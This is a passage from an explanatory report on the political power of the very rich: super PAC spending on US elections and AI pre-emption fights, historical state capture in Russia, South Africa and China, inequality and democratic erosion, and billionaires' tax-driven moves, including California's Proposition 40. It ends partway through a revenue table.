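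Crypto money had more success in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of $48.5 million backed winners. Primaries have fewer voters and every candidate belongs to the same party, so advertising can probably sway voters more easily. But crypto groups may also have been better at picking strong candidates there.

### Musk in government

Musk got more for his money in 2024. Trump put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a task force for cutting federal spending, and gave cabinet posts to other billionaires, including Howard Lutnick at Commerce and Linda McMahon at Education. The venture capitalist David Sacks became the White House's lead on AI and crypto.

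Musk's donations probably helped him get the job, though Trump also liked surrounding himself with businesspeople, and Musk was already famous and owned a major social network. A separate question is whether DOGE did things that Trump's administration would not have done anyway, and the answer seems to differ between two agencies.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could have supervised a payment service that Musk's social network, X, was planning. In February 2025, while DOGE staff were inside the bureau, the administration ordered it to stop nearly all its work. Musk stood to benefit and had a way to influence the decision. But officials in Trump's first term had also tried to weaken the bureau, and Project 2025, a conservative plan for his second, had called for abolishing it, so the administration would probably have acted against it even without Musk.

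Musk's influence is easier to see in the closure of USAID, the foreign aid agency. Project 2025 had proposed shrinking it, and DOGE helped to dismantle it within weeks. A donor appears to have changed what the government did, with severe consequences for people who relied on the aid. But the closure brought no obvious profit to Musk's companies, so it fits the definition of state capture less well than the more general worry about unelected power.

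DOGE fell far short of its main goal. Musk had talked about cutting $2 trillion, yet total federal spending rose in the 2025 fiscal year.

Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and fell out with Trump within days. Trump had just withdrawn the nomination of Jared Isaacman, a Musk ally, to run NASA, one of SpaceX's biggest customers. Musk attacked the president's main tax and spending bill, which he said would increase the deficit. The bill ended a tax credit for buyers of electric cars, including Teslas. Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, and Tesla lost about $150 billion in market value in one day.

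The dispute was an unusually direct test of whether a donor's threat could change votes in Congress. Musk promised to help defeat Republicans who had campaigned on cutting spending and then voted for the bill. All but five Republicans in Congress voted for it, and Trump signed it on 4 July. Musk announced a new political party, which came to little, and by the next year he was again the Republicans' biggest donor.

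Musk had seemed much more powerful in December 2024, when he posted more than 100 times against a bipartisan bill to keep the government funded. He said anyone who voted for it deserved to lose their seat. Trump came out against the bill the same day, and House leaders dropped it. Musk may have helped persuade Trump. But when the two disagreed, Republicans followed the president, who could also threaten their careers and had far more support among their voters. Trump renominated Isaacman in November 2025, after he and Musk had reconciled.

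### The fight over state AI laws

The House version of the same 2025 tax bill would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. It passed by a single vote in May, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known about the clause. Once the clause became well known, Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties campaigned against it. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

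AI companies had lobbied for pre-emption, so this was a clear defeat for much of the industry. The episode also suggests that the industry has the most influence over provisions that get little public attention. The clause passed one chamber as an obscure part of a bill of more than 1,000 pages, but legislators rejected it almost unanimously when they had to vote on it in public.

Leading the Future launched the following month, so its spending cannot explain why the moratorium got as far as it did. The group was active by the end of the year, when Republican leaders tried to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

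Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funds from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. Several of Leading the Future's main funders are also major Trump donors, which gave them a way to reach him. But his administration was already hostile to regulation and wanted to stay ahead of China in AI. The donors may have affected how much priority it gave to pre-empting state laws, but there is little evidence that they changed its position.

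An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the privacy group EPIC has since contested every federal move towards pre-emption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lasting pre-emption would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House AI bill that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After seven weeks of comments they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower pre-emption. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Commerce Department official, according to the announcement on Capitol Releases.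 Some advocates of regulation still opposed its pre-emption language, including Americans for Responsible Innovation in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

The FRONTIER Act would give the industry something closer to a national standard, but with more oversight than Leading the Future's funders seem to have wanted. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. At the start of December 2026, the states remain the main source of AI rules in the United States.

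### Are legislators still afraid of the money?

Donors mostly did not get to choose the next Congress in 2026. But industry super PACs care about how legislators vote, and a group that loses an election can still frighten the politicians who watched it.

Crypto provides the best evidence for this. Fairshake's network spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown in 2024, and claimed credit when he lost. The next year, 18 Democratic senators and 102 Democrats in the House voted for a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value. Trump's support can explain the Republican votes much better than the Democratic ones. White attributes much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress to fear of their dominance, which she thinks the midterms have reduced.

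Fear is only one explanation for Democrats' support. The law also set rules for the reserves behind stablecoins, and some Democrats may have thought modest regulation was better than none. Researchers could help separate these explanations by checking whether Democrats who expected a hard race were more likely to support the law than similar Democrats in safe seats.

Candidates seem less afraid of the AI industry's spending. Leading the Future spent heavily against Bores in the spring, yet Sledge observed that by autumn candidates were competing to look tougher on AI. A threat to run advertisements is weak when the sponsor is unpopular, because the target can campaign against the sponsor. AI was also familiar to voters in 2026, with data centres going up near people's homes and many workers worried about their jobs, whereas crypto had been obscure to most voters in 2024.

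Some effects, though, would not appear in any vote or filing. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might never introduce an AI bill. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and its backers could easily replace what it spent. The number of AI bills that ambitious state legislators sponsor in 2027 may be a better measure of its influence than anything that happened in November.

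Republicans also have reason to listen to Musk even after an election defeat, because they relied on his super PAC's field operation in Texas to turn out their voters. An expert quoted in *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026) argues that donors on this scale help to set a party's agenda whether or not its candidates win. Backing one party so heavily also carries a risk for Musk, as Democrats have promised to investigate his businesses and his ties to Trump when they take control of Congress in January.

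## When have private owners captured a state, and when has the state subdued them?

American donors in 2024 and 2026 faced a government with long-established laws on property, banking and tax, but in the 1990s governments in the former Soviet bloc were still writing theirs, and a firm could try to buy the laws it wanted. In the summer of 1999, interviewers for the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development visited nearly 4,000 firms in 22 of these countries to find out how common this was.

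Managers rated how much six practices had affected their business: the sale of parliamentary votes, of presidential decrees, of criminal court decisions and of commercial court decisions, the misuse of central bank funds, and illicit payments to parties and campaigns. Hellman and colleagues averaged the shares of firms that reported a significant effect and used these averages to divide the countries into two groups of eleven. In the high-capture group, which included Russia, Ukraine and Latvia, more than a quarter of firms reported a significant effect. Poland, Hungary and Estonia were in the low-capture group.

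Managers might have known little more than rumour about what other firms had bought, so the interviewers also asked them how often their own firms made unofficial payments to influence new laws, decrees or regulations. *Intervention, corruption and capture* (Hellman and Schankerman, 2000) classed a firm as a captor if its manager answered "sometimes" or more often. Presumably some captors lied and were missed, but few firms would have admitted to payments they hadn't made.

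According to Hellman and Kaufmann, captors in high-capture countries grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were over five times as likely to report that their property had become more secure. But capture hurt everyone else, and firms in these countries grew on average less than half as fast as firms in low-capture countries, where captors gained little from their payments.

Large companies left over from communism already had influence and didn't need to buy it, but new private firms with insecure property often did so to compete with them. The firms that captured the state were therefore mostly not the biggest, and in many cases they captured it before they became rich.

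The survey cannot prove that capture caused the differences in growth, since fast-growing firms also have more cash for bribes. Research within Russia gets around part of this problem because differences between countries cannot explain its results. Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev, whose 2005 study Kaufmann summarises, searched regional laws from 1992 to 2000 for special treatment of particular firms, and measured capture by how concentrated that treatment was among a few firms. Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev report that as capture increased, firms without political influence lost productivity, sales and investment, and regional governments collected less tax.

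Belarus and Uzbekistan also had low capture scores, although neither was a well-run democracy. Hellman and colleagues suggest that their governments were so dominant, and their private sectors so small, that firms had little chance of capturing the state. Elsewhere, civil liberties seem to have limited capture. They estimate that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could reduce the share of firms affected by 15 to 30 percentage points. A low score can therefore mean either that the public is able to restrain both owners and rulers or that nobody can restrain the rulers.

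### Russia: the oligarchs win, then lose

Hellman and Schankerman found that economic reform did much less to improve government in countries where state capture was high. Advocates of privatisation had expected the new owners to demand honest courts and clear laws, but reform probably did less in these countries because the firms that stood to gain had helped to design it. Russia's loans-for-shares scheme is the best-known example of a reform designed this way.

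In 1995 Boris Yeltsin's government was short of cash, and he seemed likely to lose the 1996 presidential election to the Communists. Vladimir Potanin, a banker, proposed that banks lend the government money and hold shares in state companies as security. If the government failed to repay the loans by September 1996, the banks could sell the shares.

The government auctioned the right to make these loans in November and December 1995, and let the interested banks run the auctions. Potanin's bank organised the auction for 38% of Norilsk Nickel, a huge mining company. It won with a bid of $170.1 million, $100,000 above the minimum, after the organisers excluded a rival bid of $355 million. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, ran the sale of the oil company Yukos and ended up with 78% of it for about $309 million. Within two years Yukos was worth several billion dollars. The government never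 repaid the loans, and the banks sold most of the shares to companies they controlled.

The bankers could expect to keep these companies only if Yeltsin won. His approval rating was below 10% at the start of 1996. The bankers paid for much of his campaign, and two media owners, Boris Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky, used their national television channels to support it. Yeltsin won the July run-off with 54% of the vote. Potanin became first deputy prime minister the following month, and Berezovsky soon joined the Security Council.

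This is strong evidence of capture, because the bankers proposed the rule, ran the auctions and then helped keep in office the president who had approved them. But officials had their own reasons to agree, as they wanted to create private owners quickly so that a Communist government could not easily undo their reforms. The political scientist Daniel Treisman argued in 2010 that the scheme's notoriety is overblown, because it covered only about a dozen companies, and existing managers rather than bankers gained control of several of them.

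The bankers' power did not last. Vladimir Putin won the presidency in March 2000, and police arrested Gusinsky in June. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he agreed to sell his media business to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, which took over his television channel the next year. Kaufmann recounts that in July 2000 Putin told business leaders they had largely formed the state themselves, so they should not "blame the mirror". By most accounts, the unwritten deal was that they could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Berezovsky fell out with Putin and went into exile.

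Khodorkovsky, by then the richest person in Russia, funded opposition parties, lobbied parliament against higher oil taxes, discussed selling a large stake in Yukos to an American oil company, and confronted Putin about official corruption at a televised meeting. Armed agents arrested him in October 2003. The tax authorities claimed more than $20 billion from Yukos, and in December 2004 the state auctioned its main production unit to an unknown company that Rosneft, the state oil company, bought within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014 an international tribunal in The Hague found that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, not to collect tax.

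The Russian government still did not serve the public after it subdued the oligarchs. Putin's friends, including Arkady Rotenberg and Gennady Timchenko, made fortunes from state contracts and the oil trade. Russia had moved from private owners capturing the state towards what Kaufmann calls capture *by* the state.

### South Africa: the Guptas and the courts

The three Gupta brothers, who moved to South Africa from India in the 1990s, were far from the country's richest people when Jacob Zuma became president in 2009. Their main asset was their relationship with him, and one of his sons was their business partner.

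Under Zuma, allies of the Gupta family came to run the state companies that spent the most. Transnet, the rail and ports company, agreed in 2014 to buy 1,064 locomotives for 54.5 billion rand, up from an original estimate of 38.6 billion. One Chinese supplier agreed to pay companies linked to the Guptas about a fifth of the value of its largest contract.

Eskom, the electricity company, helped the Gupta family to acquire a coal mine from the commodities company Glencore. Eskom first refused to raise the price it paid for the mine's coal and claimed a penalty of over 2 billion rand from the mine. Glencore then sold the mine to a Gupta company. When the buyers ran short of money in April 2016, Eskom paid them about 660 million rand in advance for coal.

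An inquiry led by the judge Raymond Zondo heard more than 300 witnesses and published its findings in 2022. It estimated that state capture had tainted about 57 billion rand of public spending, nearly all of it at Transnet and Eskom, and that the Guptas' businesses had received at least 15 billion rand.

Inflated contracts alone would be corruption under existing rules, but the family's influence over who held office is stronger evidence of capture. Mcebisi Jonas's account of being offered the finance ministry was one of several like it. In December 2015, weeks after Jonas refused, Zuma dismissed the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, and appointed Des van Rooyen, a little-known member of parliament. According to phone records, van Rooyen had repeatedly been near the Guptas' home in the preceding days. The rand and bank shares fell sharply. Business leaders and senior figures in the ruling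 African National Congress (ANC) protested, and Zuma replaced van Rooyen after four days.

The family lost its hold over the next two years. South Africa's big banks closed the accounts of its companies. Thuli Madonsela, whose job as public protector was to investigate government misconduct, called for a judicial inquiry in a 2016 report, and a court later ordered Zuma to set one up. In 2017 journalists published a huge collection of leaked emails from the Guptas' businesses. Cyril Ramaphosa, himself a very wealthy businessman, narrowly won the ANC leadership that December, and the party forced Zuma to resign in February 2018.

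South Africans removed the captors from power, but punishing them was much harder. Zuma went to prison in 2021, but only briefly and for refusing to testify to the inquiry. The Guptas had moved to Dubai, and in 2023 a court in the United Arab Emirates refused to extradite two of the brothers.

### China: Jack Ma's speech

Jack Ma founded Alibaba, China's largest online retailer, and controlled Ant Group, whose payment app had around a billion users. Ant planned to list its shares on 5 November 2020 and raise at least $34 billion, in what would have been the world's largest initial share sale. On 24 October Ma gave a speech in Shanghai accusing Chinese banks of having a "pawnshop" mentality and regulators of stifling innovation.

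Regulators summoned Jack Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing the next day. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had made the decision personally. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, keeping about 6% of the votes.

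There was a good case for regulating Ant more strictly. It arranged an enormous volume of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would bear most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. Draft rules published on the day of Ma's summons would have made online lenders fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. Regulators in many countries might have wanted something similar. But it was unusual that Chinese regulators could stop the biggest share sale in history two days before it was due, and that Ant's owner could not appeal to an independent court or complain in the press.

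Ma kept a fortune of more than $20 billion, and Xi invited him to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025, when the economy was weak and the government wanted more private investment. Even in China, owners still have structural power, but there it gets them better treatment without giving them a say in who governs.

### What decided the outcome?

| Case | Police and prosecutors | Courts | Rival elites | Press | Result |
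| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia, 1995–1996 | Under a president who needed the bankers | Weak | Leading bankers united behind Yeltsin | Main channels backed Yeltsin | Bankers gained companies and office |
| Russia, 2000–2005 | Under a popular president | Followed the Kremlin | Oligarchs divided | State took over the main channels | President subdued the oligarchs |
| South Africa, 2009–2018 | Weakened by Zuma's appointees | Independent | Strong, in the ANC and business | Free | Partial capture, then defeat |
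| China, 2020–2023 | Under the Communist Party | Under the party | None that could protect Ma | Censored | Party subdued Ma |

Unlike the colonial trading companies, none of these owners had soldiers, so they depended on whoever commanded the police. The Russian bankers were powerful while Yeltsin needed their money and television channels. Putin was popular, had risen through the security services, and did not need the bankers.

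A ruler's protection can account for most of a connected business's value, and owners who depend on it have influence only as long as the ruler does. The economist Raymond Fisman tested the value of such protection in Indonesia using rumours about President Suharto's health. Kaufmann notes that when the rumours were bad, shares in companies close to Suharto fell more than others.

Independent courts make it harder for owners to capture a state and harder for a state to crush owners. In Russia, weak courts let Khodorkovsky acquire Yukos through a rigged auction, and then let the government take it from him. In South Africa, the courts helped to bring down a president without ruining businesspeople who had opposed him. The United States is closer to South Africa than to Russia in this respect. When Trump threatened Musk's government contracts in 2025, Musk's companies could have sued.

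The response of other wealthy people and firms also mattered. South African banks and investors punished Zuma's choice of finance minister within days, which supports the view that private wealth can check a government. Russian oligarchs had spent years fighting each other over companies, and most did little to help Khodorkovsky. Wealth is probably a better check when many people hold it and the courts protect them.

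Three famous cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since courts, the press and political competition tend to be strong or weak together. But the business survey is consistent with these cases. Among post-communist countries, those that changed their governments more often made more progress with economic reform. Hellman and Kaufmann argue that competition for political influence is one of the best protections against capture.

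### How captured are rich democracies?

Kaufmann has since built an index covering 172 countries from 1996 to 2022. It combines 19 existing measures in three groups. The first covers corruption in the legislature, courts, executive and media, as well as the independence of the highest court. The second covers matters such as vote buying, the disclosure of campaign donations, and whether political power depends on wealth. The third combines general ratings of government with the shares of income and wealth held by the richest 1% and 0.1%. Kaufmann ranks countries within each group and averages the three ranks to give a score from 0 (least captured) to 100 (most captured).

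The Nordic countries and the Netherlands do well on both capture and ordinary corruption. In Kaufmann's summary, the United States, Britain, Chile and Hungary all look much worse on capture. The American score rose substantially after 1996, with a sharp increase from 2017, and began to fall after Trump's first term. It stays below 40 throughout the charts in Kaufmann (2025), *From Corruption to Governance to the ‘Elephant in the Room’*. Kaufmann calls the index preliminary and warns against reading much into differences of less than 5 to 8 points.

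The index is a poor test of whether great wealth leads to capture, because inequality is one of its components. Suppose two countries differ only in their top income and wealth shares, with one at the 20th percentile and the other at the 80th. Inequality makes up half of the third group, so the second country scores about 30 points higher there and about 10 points higher overall. It would look more captured even if its rich had no political influence. The index also does not identify who has captured the state, so a high score could describe Russia under Yeltsin's bankers or under Putin.

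### Does inequality weaken democracy?

In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes study democratic erosion, in which elected leaders weaken the courts, legislature, press or elections that constrain them. Inequality is not part of the definition of erosion. Their main data cover 92 countries between 1995 and 2020 and include 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries.

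They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it. Each extra point was associated with about 7% higher odds that a country was experiencing erosion in a given year. The predicted chance was 4% for a country as equal as Sweden (Gini 26.4), 8.4% for one as unequal as the United States (38.4), and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. These figures include periods of erosion that had begun in earlier years, and the periods lasted nine years on average, so the chance of one starting in a given year was lower.

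The relationship held in more than 100 statistical models, using different measures of inequality, lists of eroding countries and controls such as national income. This is reassuring, but less so than 100 independent tests would be, because most of the models reuse the same 23 periods. The share of wealth held by the richest 1% was the best predictor by a small margin. In the United States that group includes over a million households, so the result is limited evidence about billionaires in particular.

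Rau and Stokes argue that inequality weakens democracy mainly through its effect on voters, rather than through rich people buying the state. In their account, inequality makes many voters feel left behind and distrustful of institutions, and divides parties more bitterly. A politician can then attack the courts or the press and keep supporters who would rather accept that than let the other party win. The rich need not want this leader or benefit from the result. Incomes became more equal, for example, under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, both of whom weakened democratic checks.

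Limits on donations and lobbying might stop rich people from buying the state, but they would do much less about voters' resentment. A leader who rises by exploiting that resentment may also turn on the rich, or reward those who cooperate, as Putin did. Rau and Stokes found that inequality still predicted democratic erosion after they controlled for polarisation, so inequality may also weaken democracy in other ways. Political spending by the rich could be one of them, but the study did not measure it.

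Inequality may not be what causes erosion. Erosion might instead increase inequality, for example if leaders hand public assets to their friends, or a third factor might cause both. Rau and Stokes argue that reverse causation is unlikely. They also compared each country with itself over time, and inequality still predicted erosion. This rules out fixed national characteristics, such as a colonial past, as the explanation, but not changes that affect both, such as a financial crisis or the collapse of an industry. The relationship is strong enough to take seriously, but the size of any causal effect remains uncertain.

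*Rising Wealth Inequality and Democratic Backsliding across U.S. States*, a working paper, compares the 50 US states, which avoids some problems of comparing countries because the states share a constitution and a federal government. Democracy scores tended to fall in states where wealth inequality rose, even after allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. The relationship was strongest for the wealth shares of the richest groups, up to the top 0.01%. Where inequality was rising, democratic decline accompanied growing Republican strength in the state legislature, so party politics may explain part of the pattern. The paper also assigns fortunes to the states where their owners live, although owners can easily spend on politics in other states.

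## Can the very rich escape a government by moving their money, homes or citizenship?

The Guptas avoided a South African trial by moving to Dubai, but moving wealth abroad can expose it to other governments. Roman Abramovich, who made a fortune in Russian oil, had put much of his wealth out of the Russian government's reach. By 2021 he had Israeli and Portuguese citizenship as well as Russian, and he owned Chelsea, a London football club. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Britain and the European Union froze his assets over alleged ties to Putin, which he disputes. He had to sell Chelsea, and the £2.5 billion from the sale went into a frozen British bank account.

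### What each move escapes

An owner can move assets, tax residence, citizenship or a company's legal home, and can usually move one without the others. All of these moves are forms of jurisdictional arbitrage, but each lets the owner escape different laws.

| What moves | What it can escape | What it usually cannot escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | Seizure and currency controls at home | Home taxes on worldwide income, and the laws of the country that holds the assets |
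| Tax residence | Taxes that depend on where the owner lives | Taxes on local property and business, and US federal tax for Americans |
| Citizenship | Travel restrictions and, for Americans, future US tax on foreign income | Taxes where the owner lives, sanctions and most criminal charges |
| A company's legal home | Rules on directors' duties and shareholders' rights | Taxes on local sales, and labour, safety and environmental law |

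Moving assets abroad used to be an easy way to evade tax, because foreign banks rarely told an owner's government about an account. A 2010 US law made foreign banks report Americans' accounts, and more than 100 countries now exchange similar information. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in 2023 that this kind of evasion had fallen by about two thirds in ten years.

Changing tax residence is legal and can save a lot of money. In November 2023, Jeff Bezos announced that he was moving from Washington State to Florida, and said he wanted to be near his parents and his rocket company. Washington had recently introduced a 7% tax on large capital gains, and Florida has no such tax. Bezos then sold about $8.5 billion of Amazon shares, so the move probably saved him nearly $600 million.

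A departing billionaire's business still pays tax where it operates. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, point out that if Tesla makes 20% of its US sales in California, it pays Californian corporate tax on 20% of its US profits wherever Elon Musk lives. The state mainly loses the owner's income tax.

A company can change its legal home without moving its workers. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a Tesla pay package for Musk worth about $56 billion. Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation from Delaware to Texas the next month, and Tesla's shareholders voted in June to do the same. Texas later let companies require shareholders to own 3% of the stock before suing directors on the company's behalf. Tesla adopted this rule, which excludes almost all shareholders because a 3% stake costs tens of billions of dollars. The pay case stayed in Delaware despite the move,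 and the state's supreme court restored the package in December 2025.

Delaware gets more than a quarter of its revenue from companies incorporated there. In March 2025, while other companies were talking about leaving, the state made it easier for controlling shareholders to defend in court the deals they make with their own companies. This is a fairly clear case of a threat to leave changing a law, and the threat was believable partly because leaving costs a company so little.

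### Buying a citizenship

St Kitts and Nevis, in the Caribbean, started the first modern citizenship-by-investment programme in 1984. Buyers usually apply through a licensed agent, and a private firm checks their background and the source of their money. If officials approve, the buyer pays and receives a passport, often within a year and without having to live in the country. Caribbean countries agreed in 2024 to charge at least $200,000. Turkey instead requires applicants to buy $400,000 of property, which they can sell after three years.

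The sociologist Kristin Surak found in *The Golden Passport* (2023) that tens of thousands of people a year get citizenship this way, counting family members, and that Turkey grants about half of these citizenships. Many buyers come from China, Russia and the Middle East, and they are more often business owners with a few million dollars than billionaires. They mostly want easier travel, or somewhere to go if their own government turns on them. Tax is rarely the main reason, because nearly all countries tax people by residence rather than citizenship.

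Other governments decide how useful a purchased passport is. The EU ended visa-free travel for citizens of Vanuatu in 2024 because it objected to how Vanuatu sold citizenship.

Malta could offer buyers more, because its citizens can live and work anywhere in the EU. It charged at least €600,000 for citizenship, plus a property purchase or lease and a charitable donation. The European Commission sued, and on 29 April 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled against Malta in case C-181/23. The court said that member states decide who their citizens are but must respect EU law in doing so. It found that Malta had turned nationality into a commercial transaction, breaking its duty of cooperation with the other member states, which have to admit anyone Malta naturalises. The court's adviser had recommended ruling for Malta, arguing that EU law does not require a genuine link between a citizen and a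 country. Malta ended the scheme that July. The ruling does not cover programmes that sell only residence, or countries outside the EU.

The US "gold card", which Trump created by executive order in September 2025, sells permanent residence. An individual gives the government $1 million and pays a $15,000 processing fee. A successful applicant can later apply for citizenship in the usual way, but immediately owes US tax on worldwide income. This makes the card unattractive to anyone trying to avoid tax.

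Officials sometimes grant citizenship at their discretion, without any published price. New Zealand made the American investor Peter Thiel a citizen in 2011, although he had spent only 12 days there and the normal requirement was 1,350 days over five years. The minister used a power reserved for exceptional circumstances, citing Thiel's investments and philanthropy. Citizenship later let Thiel buy a large lakeside estate without the approval that foreigners need, but the local council refused him permission to build a luxury lodge on it.

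### What it costs to leave

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American billionaire who moves to Monaco still owes federal income tax. Americans who move to Puerto Rico, a US territory, are an exception and can avoid federal tax on most income they earn there. Others must give up their citizenship to escape federal income tax, and wealthy people who do this face an exit tax. The government treats their assets as if they had sold them the day before they gave up citizenship, and taxes the gains at up to 23.8%.

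If nearly all of Musk's $890 billion is unrealised gains, giving up US citizenship would cost him around $210 billion in exit tax. But the tax does not apply to gains made after a person gives up citizenship. Eduardo Saverin, a co-founder of Facebook, renounced his US citizenship in 2011, months before the company listed its shares, and so avoided US tax on most of their growth since then.

Several European countries, including France, Germany and Norway, have exit taxes too. US states do not, and people can move freely between them, so a billionaire can escape a state much more easily than the country.

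### How many rich people move?

Cristobal Young, Charles Varner and two Treasury economists studied the tax returns of everyone in the United States who earned at least $1 million in a year between 1999 and 2011. About 2.4% of them moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9% of the general population. Those who moved favoured low-tax states, but nearly all of that preference was due to moves to Florida. Texas also has no income tax but did not attract them in the same way. People usually earn this much in the middle of their careers, when they have families, colleagues and clients where they live.

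Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu found a bigger response in California, which raised its top income tax rates by up to 3 percentage points in 2012. An extra 0.8% of the affected taxpayers left. Many others stayed but reported less income, and together these responses cost the state about 45% of the extra revenue in the first year.

European research on wealth taxes also finds that the rich respond, but not that they leave en masse. According to a summary by Boll and colleagues, the number of wealthy taxpayers in Madrid, the only Spanish region without a wealth tax, rose by 7.5% relative to other regions. Some of these people had only claimed that a second home in Madrid was their main one. In Switzerland, raising a canton's wealth tax by 1 percentage point reduced its taxable wealth by 43%, but only a quarter of this reduction came from people moving. The Spanish and Swiss studies both imply that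 each extra point of annual wealth tax drives away about 10% of taxable wealth. Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller effect in Scandinavia, where an extra point reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%.

The best evidence on American billionaires comes from state estate taxes. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson (2023) found that an estate tax reduced the number of Forbes 400 members who died in a state by 35%. Younger billionaires responded less, probably because they were still running their companies.

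Using the higher European figure, Boll and colleagues estimate that California would keep 88% of the revenue from a permanent 1% wealth tax. It would lose about 10% because some billionaires would leave, and another 2% because it would no longer collect their income tax. Michel and Edwards (2026) argue in *Failures of Wealth Taxation* that wealth taxes raise little revenue and drive capital abroad. European wealth taxes often did raise little, but most exempted owner-managed businesses, which make up most of billionaires' wealth.

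Average departure rates can mislead when a tax depends on so few people. California's four richest residents held 41% of its billionaires' wealth in July 2026, so the state would lose more revenue if one of them left than it would collect from a hundred ordinary billionaires who stayed.

### Proposition 40

In late 2025 a California health workers' union proposed a one-time tax of 5% on billionaires' net worth, mainly to replace federal funding cut from health care for people on low incomes. The measure reached the November 2026 ballot as Proposition 40. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (*Proposition 40*, 2026), the tax excluded real estate and pensions, and taxpayers could spread the payments over five years at extra cost. Ninety percent of the revenue would have gone to health care.

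Billionaires living in California on 1 January 2026 would owe the tax even if they left the next day, a rule meant to stop them from avoiding it by moving. The final text appeared on 26 November 2025, which gave them about five weeks to move. Buying a house in Miami would not have been enough, because California treats people as residents until they have cut most of their personal and business ties with the state.

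Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, started moving before the cutoff. Boll and colleagues think Page might have succeeded, because he has spent most of his time in Florida since late December 2025. They doubt Brin did, because he reportedly divides his time between Nevada and California and still works at Google's parent company in Silicon Valley.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, bought property in Florida and seemed likely to leave California. But in October 2026 Meta disclosed that he had promised to stay in the state for eight years, barring "material unforeseen circumstances", in exchange for non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax (Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026)). Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with ten votes each, so selling those would have weakened his control. The deal suggests that keeping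 control of Meta mattered more to him than avoiding the tax. It also gives reason to be cautious about announcements of departure. City Journal cites interviews with 21 billionaires, nearly all of whom said they had left or planned to leave, but people campaigning against a tax have a reason to say this.

Investors did not seem to abandon California either. The state's share of US start-up investment rose from 60% in 2025 to 82% in the first half of 2026, mostly because of huge investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.

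Opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters. The main opposition committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million, over $100 million of it from Brin. It also backed two measures, Propositions 41 and 42, that conflicted with the tax and could have blocked it by winning more votes.

Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.9% to 47.1% in the count of 9 November. The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes* reports that they also rejected Proposition 41 but passed Proposition 42, which had just over 51% of the vote with about 96% of ballots counted. Proposition 42 bans new state taxes on owning financial assets, business interests and other personal property, and restricts retroactive taxes.

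### Would the tax have lost money?

Boll and colleagues estimated that the tax would raise about $104 billion. They took the $2.3 trillion that California's 250 billionaires owned in July, applied the 5% rate and subtracted 10% for avoidance. Emmanuel Saez, who worked on the estimate, had advised on the measure's design without pay.

A rival paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, estimated that the tax would raise only $30 billion. It also predicted that the state would be $38.9 billion worse off overall, because departing billionaires would stop paying income tax. *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, an essay on an earlier version of the paper, which estimated $40 billion, explains the method. It starts with the drafters' original tax base, which would yield $109.5 billion at 5%. Excluding homes and people who had left long before, such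 as Larry Ellison of Oracle, reduces this to $94.2 billion. Six publicly announced departures reduce it to $67.5 billion, and an allowance for unannounced departures reduces it to $40 billion.

The revenue estimates differ mainly because they make different assumptions about who had legally left California by 1 January. Hoover counted announced departures, which removed nearly 30% of the taxable wealth. Boll and colleagues asked whether each person would still count as a resident under California's rules. When they assumed that Page, Thiel and two others had escaped the tax, their estimate fell to $89 billion.

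Whether the state would have lost money overall depends more on how long it would go without the income tax of those who left. Hoover treated the loss as permanent. At its discount rate of 1.5% a year, losing $1 every year forever equals losing about $67 today (1 divided by 0.015). A one-time tax of $104 billion would break even if departures cost the state $1.56 billion a year forever. Boll and colleagues estimate that billionaires pay about $3.2 billion a year in Californian income tax, so those paying about half of it would have to leave. If all 250 paid the same amount, about 120 would have to leave.

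The table repeats the calculation with Hoover's revenue estimate and the midpoint of its $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion range for billionaires' annual income tax.

| | Boll and colleagues | Hoover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue from the wealth tax | $104 billion | $30 billion |
| Billionaires' yearly income tax | $3.2 billion | $4.55 billion |
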